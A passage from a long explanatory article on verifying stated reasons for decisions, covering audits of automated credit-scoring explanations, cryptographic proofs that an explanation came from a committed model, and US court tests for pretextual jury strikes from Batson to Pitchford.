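The racist system could give 88 per cent of defendants a justification that checked out, almost as many as the system that was always right. Receiving such a justification therefore favours the always-right system by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. A defendant who first thought the two systems equally likely to have assessed him should now think there is a 51 per cent chance that it was the always-right one. For 850 of the 1,235 defendants, or 69 per cent, either decision could be given a justification that checked out.

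Zhou and Joachims then looked at what would happen if defendants could compare their cases. The third column of the table shows, for the average justification, what percentage of the defendants it fitted had received the same decision. For the racist system this was 62 per cent, so more than a third of the people to whom the stated reason applied had been treated differently. But the figure was only 67 per cent for the system that was always right, because short justifications leave out so much that they often conflict even when the decisions are correct. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold that would separate honest systems from dishonest ones.

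The clearest sign came from justifications that outsiders might propose themselves. When these could mention race, the figure for the racist system rose to 92 per cent, while the others hardly changed. But outsiders can make this comparison without an explanation from the decider, as long as they have the decisions and the facts of each case. Zhou and Joachims conclude that a right to an explanation may not help much in finding out whether a system as a whole is fair.

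These results suggest that a single checkable reason won't reliably expose a dishonest decider. They don't show that the racist decisions were justified, because a fact can count in favour of a decision while other facts count more heavily against it. If there is a presentable reason for calling a defendant high risk and another for calling him low risk, neither is enough by itself. By contrast, a valid proof of a theorem rules out a valid proof of the opposite (assuming that mathematics is consistent). To justify a decision about the defendant, somebody would have to know the reasons on both sides and explain why one side outweighs the other.

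### When the history matters after all

Discrimination often doesn't show in the reason for a single decision. A bank may have a good reason to refuse an Armenian applicant who earns 28,000, but still treat her unfairly if it lends to others with the same income. If she complains that the bank applied its income standard to her because she is Armenian, examining the standard won't show whether she is right.

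One of Babic and colleagues' own examples suggests that even a justification may depend on how decisions came about. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The hospital may be right to keep its rule if the White patients are sicker, but the disparity may undermine the rule if staff are worse at recognising illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out why the disparity arose before it can say whether its decisions were justified.

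Sometimes the history is the justification. Babic and colleagues describe a queue for kidneys in which 50 White patients, all over 50 and in poor health, come before 50 Black patients, all 30 or younger and in good health. They consider the defence that the hospital assigned the places at random, though they doubt that this is ordinarily an acceptable way to allocate kidneys. A patient in place 57 can't evaluate this defence without knowing whether there was a lottery. He should be very suspicious, because a fair lottery would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws.

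Bad faith matters because it affects later decisions, even when the reason given for this one is sound. Suppose a shopkeeper's competitor bribes a loan officer to refuse her a loan, and he truthfully tells her that her income is too low. If she raises her income and reapplies, he will probably look for another reason to refuse, which she could have expected had she known his motive. Babic and colleagues accept that we want to know people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future, but they say that machines don't in general have motives we can readily discern. But a program that marks down certain surnames will keep doing so, whether or not we call this a motive.

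When more than one decision would have been acceptable, a justification also doesn't explain why one was chosen over the others. Suppose a bank has enough money for 50 loans and receives 100 equally good applications. It can truthfully tell the 50 people it refuses that the money ran out. But if the bank refuses every applicant with an Armenian surname, those applicants will want to know why it chose others over them. Courts try to answer this kind of question when they test for hidden motives.

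## Checking an automated decision's explanation from outside

The person the nightclub bouncer turned away for wearing white shoes could check that she was wearing them, that the reason fitted the outcome, and that it mentioned nothing forbidden. In the journal version of their paper on the bouncer, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) assume that the decider always gives a complete explanation, because a decider that could be vague could hide the real reason even more easily.

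An explanation can pass all three checks whatever the real reason was. Of all the possible rules that use only permissible features, exactly half fit the applicant's result, because every rule that refuses her has an opposite that approves her. Each further applicant with different figures eliminates half of the remaining rules. But 20 yes-or-no features give about a million different kinds of applicant, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of about a million, and halving that ten times still leaves an enormous number. However many applicants are compared, at least one rule will fit all their results unless two of them have the same permissible features and different results.

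### Two people who should have had the same result

Le Merrer and Trédan give the example of a club that admits people in disguise if they are under 60 but turns them away if they are older. The club tells a 62-year-old that it doesn't let in people in disguise. If a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, Le Merrer and Trédan call the two people an incoherent pair. A rule about disguises would have treated them the same, so their ages must have made the difference.

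Such a pair exists if and only if the decider's rule depends on a forbidden feature. A rule that ignores forbidden features has to treat two people the same if they match in everything else. Conversely, if no incoherent pair exists among all possible applicants, the permissible features alone determine every decision, so the forbidden ones make no difference.

A single pair therefore proves that the decider has a hidden ground only if the two people match in everything the bank looked at, and applicants rarely know what that was. Le Merrer and Trédan mention that researchers counted up to 893 features in Facebook's system for placing advertisements. The proof also assumes that the rule stayed the same. If the bank tightened its standards between the two applications, or decides borderline cases at random, two identical people can get different results without any discrimination.

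The stated reason may have been relevant even if the pair is incoherent. The club may well object to disguises, but only on older people. Its explanation to the 62-year-old would then be incomplete, but not invented.

A bank can also discriminate without producing any incoherent pairs. If it refuses everyone from a postcode where most residents are Armenian, it treats everybody in that postcode alike, whatever their surname. Le Merrer and Trédan leave substitutes such as postcode aside for simplicity, and point out that they would only make discrimination harder to detect.

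### How many comparisons it takes

Campaigners have long tested clubs by sending people who differ only in skin colour. Le Merrer and Trédan tried something similar on programs that assess credit risk. They used a well-known set of German bank records, which describes 1,000 customers by 24 features and classes each as a good or bad risk. They trained 30 neural networks, which are programs that learn a rule from examples. The networks classified about 77 per cent of customers correctly.

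They treated four features as sensitive: employment, sex and personal status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. For each network, they picked 50 customers who were not in its training data. They gave each customer the sensitive features of each of the other 49 in turn and counted how often the network's assessment changed, with each change revealing an incoherent pair.

| Features swapped | Swaps that revealed a pair | Pairs for 99% confidence, as published | Pairs by the simple formula |
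|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

The last column is calculated from the chance that n swaps all fail, which is (1−p)ⁿ if each swap has a probability p of revealing a pair. Setting this chance to 0.01 with p at 4.25 per cent gives n = 107, compared with the 160 that Le Merrer and Trédan report. The estimate for random pairs in *XAudit*, (1/p) × ln(1/0.01), gives 108. The lower figure therefore seems right, and 160 is a cautious overestimate.

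A confidence of 99 per cent means that a network with this rate would go undetected only one time in a hundred. It doesn't mean that a bank that passes has a 99 per cent chance of being innocent, because that also depends on how suspicious we were beforehand. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a bank uses the four features in a way that 4.25 per cent of swaps would reveal. One swap that reveals nothing raises the chance that the bank is innocent from 50 to 51 per cent, 20 such swaps raise it to 70 per cent, and 107 raise it to 99 per cent. If we instead suspect that the bank uses only sex and status, at the rate in the table, the same 107 swaps raise it only to 57 per cent.

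The networks also varied a good deal. The standard deviation of the 4.25 per cent figure was 3.13 points, and a network one standard deviation below the average would need more than 400 swaps.

Testers can find more pairs by inventing customers. When Le Merrer and Trédan set one sensitive feature to a random value, such as an age from 18 to 100, they found pairs in about 8 per cent of attempts. But the bank might notice that some of these customers look odd, or block a user who sends hundreds of applications.

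These rates come from ordinary networks not designed to discriminate, so they may be a poor guide to a bank that discriminates on purpose. Le Merrer and Trédan show that heavy discrimination is much easier to detect. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of other applicants but only half as many Armenians with identical finances, and never approves an Armenian it would have refused under another surname. Then 30 per cent of matched pairs will reveal the discrimination, and testing 13 pairs gives a 99 per cent chance of detecting it. If the bank approves 80 per cent as many Armenians as others, a ratio that an American employment regulator uses as a rough threshold for discrimination, only 12 per cent of pairs will reveal it, and testers need 37 pairs for the same chance. A failed search is therefore good evidence against widespread discrimination, but weak evidence against discrimination that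 affects a few borderline applicants.

A single applicant can't run even 13 comparisons. Applicants could pool their results, but strangers who volunteer their letters seldom match one another. Even if there were only 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant, finding at least one of each would take about 7,500 volunteers on average. The volunteers would also have to tell one another about their savings and jobs.

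### Whether explanations make the search easier

These comparisons use only the bank's decisions, so they would work just as well if the bank never explained anything. But if the explanations are true, they can save a tester a lot of work.

*XAudit* gives an example. Suppose a bank scores applications by adding up weighted points for each feature, and tells a refused applicant which approvable application is closest to hers. The shortest route to approval changes every feature that counts, in proportion to its weight. If age counts at all, the suggested application will have a different age from hers, so one truthful answer is enough to find out whether the bank uses age.

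Explanations also helped with decision trees, where the tester saw which questions had led to each decision. In the largest trees trained on one set of credit records, she needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the customer's sex, compared with 905 using random pairs.

These savings disappear if the bank may be lying, because the tester has to verify the explanations before she can use them. Suppose the bank claims that it refuses 95 per cent of applications in a certain range. She may need about 1,060 applications from that range to estimate the true share to within five points with 99 per cent confidence. But she needs only about 90 random pairs of applications to detect a feature that changes the decision in 5 per cent of pairs. *XAudit* therefore recommends that testers who expect lies ignore explanations of this kind and compare decisions instead.

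Even that fails if the bank answers the tester's queries with a different program from the one it uses on its customers. *XAudit* concedes that no tester could detect this by asking more questions, and suggests that the bank give its program to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

### When nobody else is in the region

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study testers who can't send invented applications. A group of customers, or a charity acting for them, collects the decisions and explanations that ordinary applicants received and checks whether the explanations match the decisions.

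A local explanation here means a region around one applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there. For example, a bank might write that it refuses nearly everyone who earns between 25,000 and 32,000 and owes more than 10,000. The region contains all applicants who fit this description, and the rule is to refuse them. A charity checking this explanation can look for other people in the region and count how many got a loan. If 3 per cent did, the explanation is wrong in 3 per cent of cases. The charity decides what error it will tolerate, say 10 per cent, and tries to estimate how many of the bank's explanations exceed it.

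The charity needs more data when regions contain smaller shares of all applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest of these shares the locality of the bank's explanations. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000, the charity needs to collect about 1,000 letters to find one other person in it, and 50,000 to find 50.

Combining a little evidence from each of many regions doesn't always let the charity get by with fewer letters. Suppose each of one bank's explanations is wrong in a quarter of cases. At a second bank, half of the explanations are always right and the other half are each wrong in half of cases. If the charity finds just one other person in each region, that person will contradict the explanation a quarter of the time at either bank, so the charity couldn't tell the banks apart even with a million regions. Yet with a tolerance of 30 per cent, all of the first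 bank's explanations are acceptable and only half of the second bank's are.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a more elaborate construction to prove that the number of letters needed grows roughly as one divided by the locality. They also describe an audit whose requirements grow at the same rate, so no method can do much better in general. The auditor splits the letters into two piles and uses the decisions in one pile to check the explanations in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this audit needs

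1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

letters. Here λ is the locality, γ is the tolerated error, ε₁ is how precisely the auditor wants to apply that tolerance, and ε₂ is how precisely she wants to know the share of bad explanations. With a locality of one in 1,000, a tolerance of 10 per cent, and enough precision to separate errors of 9 and 11 per cent, this comes to about 10 million. With a locality of one in ten, it is about 100,000.

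The proof that so much data is necessary is about the hardest cases. It shows that any auditor with too few letters will misjudge some program, with some set of explanations, at least a third of the time. A particular bank may be easier to audit.

Regions tend to become tiny as the number of features grows. In an example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed, all applicants lie on three spheres, one inside another. With two features, the spheres are circles. The program approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Someone might explain a decision about an applicant on the outer sphere by drawing a straight line between the approvals and refusals near her. If the region is large, the spheres curve away from the line, and the explanation is wrong in at least a sixth of cases. A more accurate explanation can cover at most 3^(1−d) of all applicants,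 where d is the number of features. This is a third with two features and one in 81 with five. With 24 features, as in the German bank records, it is about one in 94 billion, so even if everyone on Earth applied, the region around one applicant would probably contain nobody else.

Real loan applicants' data aren't spread over a sphere, and a bank's explanation may cover many applicants even if its program uses 24 features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors, a method that looks for wide regions, can give useful and auditable explanations for tables with few columns. They expect the most trouble with data such as images, where an explanation may apply to hardly any image but its own. If a bank claims to refuse everyone who earns less than 35,000, the claim covers a large share of its applicants, so a few hundred letters might be enough to refute it, and a dishonest bank would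 be safer giving an explanation that applies to almost no other applicant.

An explanation that passes the audit may still be misleading. If all the applicants on low incomes live in the same postcode, a bank that refuses people for their postcode can truthfully report that it refuses everyone on a low income. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore regard a successful audit as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations. They recommend an auditor with access to the program, who might see its full specification or its training data.

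### Fixing the rule in advance

Even an auditor with access to the program may not find out how the bank reached a particular decision. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that however much an institution discloses about its rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case. A bank could show the auditor one program and run another. A program's log of its actions is an ordinary file that somebody can rewrite. And if the decision involves chance, as in the American lottery for immigrant visas, a corrupt official can rerun the program until it picks the people he wants, and the final draw will look as random as any other.

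Reading a program's source code has limits too. If the program learned its rule from data, the code may show only how it learned, not which rule it learned. Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Kroll and colleagues add that testing works much better on programs designed to be tested.

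They therefore want institutions to build accountability into their programs from the start. Their first aim is procedural regularity, meaning that an institution applies the same rule to everyone and fixes that rule before knowing who will be affected. They propose to guarantee this with two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

A commitment lets the bank fix its rule without revealing it. The bank combines the numbers that make up the rule with a long, secret random number, runs them through a public function that turns any input into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Cryptographers call the commitment hiding because nobody can work out the rule from the string, and binding because the bank can't find a second rule that produces the same string. If the bank later reveals the rule and the random number, anyone can run them through the function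 and check whether the result matches the published string.

In 1983, the computer scientist Manuel Blum wrote about using such methods to toss a coin over the telephone. In a simple version, one person chooses heads or tails and sends the other a commitment to that choice. The other person guesses, and then the first person reveals the choice. The commitment prevents the guesser from seeing the choice early and the chooser from changing it later.

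Revealing the bank's sealed rule would show whether the bank had followed it, but would also expose it to competitors and to applicants who want to exploit it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can prove a statement about the rule while keeping the rule secret.

In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. They look identical to him. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, she has to guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he can be practically certain that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know what they are.

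Cryptographers require such a proof to have three properties. An honest person can always convince the checker, a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985. Later work showed how to construct them for any statement that someone who knew the secret could check quickly.

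The bank can prove the statement "our sealed rule refuses this application" to somebody who doesn't have the rule, because anyone who had it could check the statement by running the rule. In modern versions of these proofs, the bank sends a single short file, which the applicant's computer checks, instead of answering 20 rounds of questions. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* outlines how to combine commitments and such proofs into a log of automated decisions whose integrity the public can verify.

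### A refusal with a proof attached

Le Merrer and Trédan ended their paper by calling for provable explanations, and wrote that they knew of nobody who had adapted these methods to explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, did so, also using the example of a bank that refuses a loan. They set five requirements:

1. The bank uses the same model for every applicant.
2. It follows the agreed method for producing explanations correctly.
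3. The model it explains is the one that made the decision.
4. The model stays secret, apart from what the decisions and explanations themselves reveal.
5. The proofs are reliable, so that an honest bank can always produce a valid one and a dishonest bank practically never can.

The system has two phases. First, the bank publishes a one-time commitment to the numbers in its model. The model's general design is public, and the settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the commitment. Then, for each application, the bank sends the applicant its decision, an explanation and a proof, and her computer checks the proof against the commitment. Everyone must see the same commitment, since otherwise the bank could use a different model for each applicant.

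The explanations come from LIME, a popular method that generates applications similar to the real one and runs the model on each. It then finds a simple weighted sum of the features that approximates the results, counting the most similar applications most heavily. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. In the experiments, LIME generated 300 applications each time and reported the five most important features.

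If the bank could choose the invented applications, it might pick ones that made it look good. Yadav and colleagues prevent this with a method much like the telephone coin toss. The bank commits to a random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and the sum of the two determines which applications LIME invents, so neither side can steer the choice.

They also had to save computing time, because even simple calculations become slow when a computer has to prove each step. Finding the best weighted sum is particularly slow, so the bank finds it without proving the steps, then proves only that no other sum could be noticeably better. This is faster, just as checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving one.

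For the neural networks, the bank's server needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A bank with 10,000 applications a day would need up to 250 hours of computing time daily, though it could produce many proofs in parallel. However, each network was very small, with two layers of 16 units, and was trained on records with 14 to 23 features. The method seems practical for a simple credit score, but these results don't establish that it would be practical for a much larger program.

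An applicant who receives such a proof can confirm that the explanation came from the model that refused her, without seeing the model. The sceptic's first premise, that the recipient cannot check the explanation against the process that led to the decision, is therefore false in her case. She needs software to check the proof, and unless she is a cryptographer, she has to trust whoever wrote that software. But someone with no stake in the bank's success can write it, and other experts can inspect it.

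A bank could also prove with these tools that its rule does not use a particular feature, as Kroll and colleagues suggest for race in lending. A proof that the sealed rule never uses the applicant's surname would establish that no two applicants can get different results because of the surname alone, whereas a failed search for incoherent pairs always leaves some doubt. Such a proof would help an honest bank clear its name, but it would not stop a bank from using a postcode as a substitute.

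### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly doesn't make the result informative. If an applicant is far from qualifying, the model may reject every one of the invented applications, so LIME has no approvals to compare them with. Yadav and colleagues call such explanations vacuous. Their variant first searches for a nearby application with the opposite result, then explains the model's behaviour around that one. Each proof takes an average of 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17. Even with this variant, a correct explanation may be uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense if the bank's rule could be almost anything.

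The bank may also have the wrong facts. If its file gives the applicant's income as 28,000 when she earns 35,000, the bank can still produce a valid proof that its rule refuses somebody who earns 28,000. She will notice the mistake if she supplied the figure herself or the bank shows it to her, but she may miss an error in a credit score that the bank bought from another company.

Another problem is that the bank chooses which model to commit to. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions but give innocent-looking explanations. Everything the bank proved about this model would still be true. They write that preventing this requires a proof of how the bank trained the model.

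Such proofs are harder to produce. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), recent advances have made them feasible for useful but limited models. Training takes a lot of computation, and available proof systems are slow and use a lot of memory even for much simpler tasks. Most early work therefore dealt with simple models such as decision trees, and some systems prove only a random sample of the training steps. Researchers are still extending the range of models. *ZKBoost* (2026), for example, concerns XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model from many decision trees.

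Proving that the bank trained its model by an agreed method would not make the model fair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. For example, if a bank's officers used to refuse Armenians who would have repaid, a model that learns from their decisions may continue the pattern by using postcodes or employers as proxies for ethnicity. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that procedural regularity ensures that an institution applies its rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one.

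People can use commitments too. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes them for secret surveillance, where a court can't publish its orders without warning the suspects. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent, without identifying the suspects. This could expose a company that handed over more than the judge had ordered. But a judge can only commit to what she writes down, and the written order may leave out why she signed it. A loan officer could commit to his notes on an application before he sees the applicant's name, which would stop him from rewriting them later. If he decides only after seeing the name, committing to his stated reason won't show whether it was the real one.

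## How courts test a stated reason for pretext

American courts were deciding whether a stated reason was the real one long before anyone proposed cryptographic proofs, and they have often had to do so in jury selection. Before a criminal trial, the judge dismisses prospective jurors who clearly can't be impartial. The lawyers on each side may then remove a limited number of others without giving a reason. These removals are called peremptory challenges, or strikes. A prosecutor who assumes that Black jurors will side with a Black defendant can use his strikes to remove them.

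James Batson, a Black man, stood trial for burglary in Kentucky. The prosecutor struck all four Black people on the panel, and when Batson's lawyer objected, the judge remarked that the parties could "strike anybody they want to". An all-white jury convicted him. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the majority held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race, and set out three steps for testing a strike:

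1. The defendant points to circumstances that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes against Black jurors.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral explanation.
3. The judge decides whether the defendant has proved discrimination.

The prosecutor can't satisfy the second step just by saying he acted in good faith. But he doesn't need a reason strong enough to make a judge dismiss the juror.

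Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the ruling but expected the procedure to fail, for much the same reason as the sceptic. "Any prosecutor can easily assert facially neutral reasons", he wrote, and judges are badly placed to second-guess them. In real cases he cited, prosecutors had justified strikes by saying that one juror had a son about the defendant's age and another "never cracked a smile". Marshall also worried about confabulation. A prosecutor might sincerely find a Black juror "sullen" for behaviour he wouldn't notice in a white juror, and a judge with the same bias might agree. In 100 felony trials in Dallas County, Texas, in 1983 and 1984, prosecutors had struck 405 of 467 eligible Black jurors. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory challenges. The majority replied that it had no reason to think prosecutors would neglect their duty.

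### A reason that need not be plausible

Nine years later, the court had to decide how good a prosecutor's explanation must be. At a robbery trial in Missouri, a prosecutor had struck two Black men from the jury panel. He said that one of them had unkempt hair, the longest on the panel, and a moustache and goatee that looked "suspicious". A federal appeals court saw no plausible connection between the man's hair and his fitness as a juror, and called the reason a pretext.

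The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995). The second step "does not demand an explanation that is persuasive, or even plausible", as long as it is race-neutral. A silly reason goes on to the third step, where the judge may well disbelieve it. The appeals court had asked whether the reason was reasonable, when it should have asked whether it was genuine. In philosophers' terms, judges are looking for the prosecutor's motivating reason, and a poor normative reason, such as a distrust of beards, can still be what moved him.

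In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens asked why a prosecutor could satisfy the court by saying that a juror's surname began with S, but not by saying "I had a hunch". He wanted the reason to relate to the trial. He also quoted a Missouri court's warning that prosecutors could otherwise learn neutral explanations by rote and turn the procedure into a "charade".

The defence can test the surname, though, in a way it can't test the hunch. If the prosecutor strikes a Black juror called Sanders and keeps a white one called Smith, the defendant's lawyer can ask the prosecutor why. The judge can compare even a foolish reason with the prosecutor's other choices if it refers to something other people can observe or look up.

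### Reasons that leave no trace

*Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel, Downard and colleagues, 2020) examined 683 decisions by California's courts of appeal between 2006 and 2018. In 480 of these cases, the defence had objected to a prosecutor's strikes against Black jurors. The table shows how often prosecutors gave various reasons in those cases. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many prosecutors gave several reasons.

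| Reason for striking a Black juror | Cases | Share of 480 | What an appeal court can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeanour | 180 | 37.5% | Only what the lawyers and the judge said about it at the time |
| Distrust of the police or the courts | 167 | 34.8% | The juror's recorded answers |
| Closeness to someone who had been stopped, arrested or convicted | 160 | 33.3% | The juror's recorded answers |
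| The juror's own bad experience with the police or courts | 104 | 21.7% | The juror's recorded answers |
| Neighbourhood | 12 | 2.5% | The juror's questionnaire |

A transcript preserves what a juror said but not how she looked while saying it. If a prosecutor claims that she seemed hostile, the defendant's lawyer can deny it and the judge can rule on it. But judges often rule without addressing whether the description was accurate, and afterward there is no record of her demeanor to check it against.

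Reasons of this kind are also easy to find. Prosecutors in the study had struck one Black juror for crossing her arms and seeming "a little hostile", and another for being over-eager, so a prosecutor who wants to remove a juror can cite either too much enthusiasm or too little. Semel and colleagues also found that California prosecutors' training manuals contained instructions to rely on their "gut reactions" to jurors, along with long lists of race-neutral reasons that courts had already accepted. A reason from such a list may be true, but a prosecutor can also use the list to hide his real reason.

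The courts of appeal found a mistake in the handling of these objections in only 18 of the 683 cases, or 2.6 per cent. That figure doesn't show how many of the reasons were true, because appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge, who saw the prosecutor, about whether he was believable. Semel told Law360 that the statistics are also somewhat skewed because her group could get reliable data only from appeals. Appeals don't give a fair picture of trials in general, since a defendant has no reason to appeal about a strike if the trial judge blocks it or the jury acquits. The federal appeals court that later reviewed some California convictions ruled for the defendant in 15 per cent of such cases, but those defendants may have had unusually strong claims.

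The Supreme Court dealt with part of the problem in *Snyder*, a Louisiana case. A prosecutor said he had struck a Black student teacher from the jury because the man looked nervous and because the trial might clash with his university work. The trial judge allowed the strike without explanation. As Semel and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court refused to presume that the judge had believed the remark about nervousness. It looked only at the other reason, and found that the prosecutor had kept white jurors whose obligations were at least as pressing.

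### Evidence that exposed false reasons

Comparing jurors this way follows the same logic as Le Merrer and Trédan's search for incoherent pairs. Such comparisons became the main test after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), another case from Dallas County. Twenty of the 108 people on the panel were Black. Nine of them were excused for cause or by agreement, prosecutors struck ten, and one served. The court said this was unlikely to have happened by chance, but found side-by-side comparisons between jurors "more powerful" than the numbers.

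For example, prosecutors claimed they had struck a Black man named Billy Jean Fields from the jury because he would not vote for a death sentence if the defendant could be rehabilitated. Fields had said nearly the opposite. When the defence pointed this out, the prosecutor brought up the criminal conviction of Fields's brother. The court thought the new reason looked like an afterthought. It could notice the change only because the prosecutor had been made to commit to the first reason.

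Real jurors are never identical, so a mismatch between two of them is weaker evidence than an incoherent pair. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a white juror is comparable only if all of the prosecutor's reasons apply to him. Otherwise, a prosecutor who honestly weighed several things together will look inconsistent. This worry is reasonable, since Zhou and Joachims found that short justifications often conflict even when the decisions behind them are correct.

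But Thomas's rule would make pretext very easy to hide. Suppose a prosecutor gives five reasons, and each applies to one white juror in five, independently of the others. Only one white juror in 3,125 will match on all five. The majority required jurors to be similar, not identical, which left judges to decide how much a particular difference matters.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how much evidence can accumulate when one prosecutor repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the murder of four people in a furniture store. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Flowers v. Mississippi, No. 17-9572*, the prosecution could have struck 36 Black jurors in the first four trials and tried to strike every one. Even if a prosecutor had an 80 per cent chance of having an honest reason to strike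 each Black juror, independent of the others, he would try to strike all 36 only about once in 3,000 times.

At the sixth trial, the prosecution kept one Black juror and struck five. SCOTUSblog reported that it asked those five an average of 29 questions each, and the white jurors who served one each. A prosecutor who asks that many questions is likely to find something to object to. He also makes his objections harder to test, because the white jurors weren't asked the same questions. One of the five knew members of Flowers's family, but so did white jurors the prosecution kept. The court overturned the conviction and suggested that the prosecutor may have accepted one Black juror only to disguise his opposition to the others.

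Sometimes the person who made the decision wrote down the real reason, as the Citibank employees did. In 1987, a Georgia jury with no Black members sentenced Timothy Foster, a Black man, to death. The prosecutors had given reasons for striking each Black prospective juror, and the state's courts had accepted them. Almost 20 years later, Foster's lawyers used Georgia's open-records law to obtain the prosecution's file. Someone had highlighted the names of Black prospective jurors in green on the jury lists. A page headed "definite NO's" listed six names, and the first five were those of Black prospective jurors.

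The Supreme Court ruled for Foster in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), relying on both the notes and comparisons between the jurors prosecutors struck and those they kept. The prosecutors had given eight reasons for striking one Black man. According to Semel and colleagues, these included that his son was close to Foster's age, that he seemed confused about the death penalty, and that his wife worked at a hospital for mentally ill people. The prosecutors had kept white jurors with sons of a similar age, white jurors who were confused about the same questions, and a white juror who worked at the same hospital. All of this was in the 1987 transcript, but nobody acted on it until the notes appeared.

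A lawyer may also reveal a hidden motive while explaining. Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection* describes a case in which the prosecution directly compared a juror's race with the defendant's. The federal appeals court held that the judge should weigh this remark when deciding whether to believe the rest of the explanation.

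None of these tests works if the judge skips the third step. Terry Pitchford, a Black man, went on trial in Mississippi for his part in a robbery in which a shop owner died. The prosecutor struck four of five Black jurors. He said one had come back 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violence, and the fourth was a young, unmarried father like Pitchford. The judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on. When the defence raised the matter again, he cut the lawyers off. PBS News (2026) identified the prosecutor as Doug Evans, who had also prosecuted Flowers.

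In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), five justices held that the defence must at least have a chance to argue that a prosecutor's stated reasons are not the actual ones. They noted that comparing jurors is "often the only way" to prove discrimination at that stage. The four dissenters, led by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought Pitchford's lawyers had never made the comparison during jury selection and that federal courts should not excuse the omission. The majority did not decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were true, and more than 20 years after the robbery, no court had completed the test.

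### Rules that stop looking for intent

In 2018, Washington's Supreme Court adopted General Rule 37, under which the defence no longer has to show a suspicious pattern before the prosecutor must explain striking a juror. The judge then asks whether an objective observer who knows that unconscious bias exists could see race or ethnicity as a factor in the strike. If so, the juror stays, whatever the prosecutor's actual motive. The rule also applies to strikes by the defence. Semel (2024), in a statement for a court case, says that her group modelled its proposals for California on the rule.

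The rule presumes that some reasons are invalid, such as distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, or having a close relationship with somebody who has been arrested. But a lawyer who wants to strike a juror for demeanour, such as sleeping, staring or giving confused answers, must promptly warn the court and the other side so that they can look for themselves, which nobody could do on appeal. If neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer confirms the behaviour, the reason doesn't count.

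California passed a similar statute in 2020, which covers criminal trials whose jury selection began in 2022 or later. Its test is a little stricter, requiring a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would see race, or another protected characteristic, as a factor. It also makes reasons based on demeanour presumptively invalid unless the judge can confirm the behaviour and the lawyer explains why it matters to the case.

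These rules cover a large share of the reasons prosecutors used to give. Among the Californian cases from before the statute that included strikes against Black jurors, more than a third involved demeanour, and about as many involved distrust of the authorities. It is harder to establish whether juries have changed. Successful appeals could become more common simply because defendants have less to prove, even if prosecutors behave as before. The makeup of juries would be a better measure, but the Death Penalty Information Center's *States' Failure to Collect Juror Race Information Contributes to Whitewashed Jury Box* reports that only 19 states ask prospective jurors about their race and ethnicity.

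People who worked on Washington's rule disagreed over whether a strike should be disallowed if the observer "could" see race as a factor, or only if the observer "would". The choice of "could" makes strikes easier to disallow, including some that a prosecutor may have made for an honest reason. A juror may really have been asleep when only the prosecutor was looking, and the defence lawyer has little incentive to confirm it. A juror who distrusts the police may really be less likely to believe a police witness. Semel and colleagues would answer that Black Americans have had more cause for such distrust, so strikes on this ground remove them disproportionately even if no prosecutor intends it. They think juries should include people with that experience.

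Both states have accepted that judges often can't determine a lawyer's motive, and have made that motive less important. Arizona went further and abolished peremptory challenges starting in 2022, as Marshall had recommended for criminal cases.

### The census question

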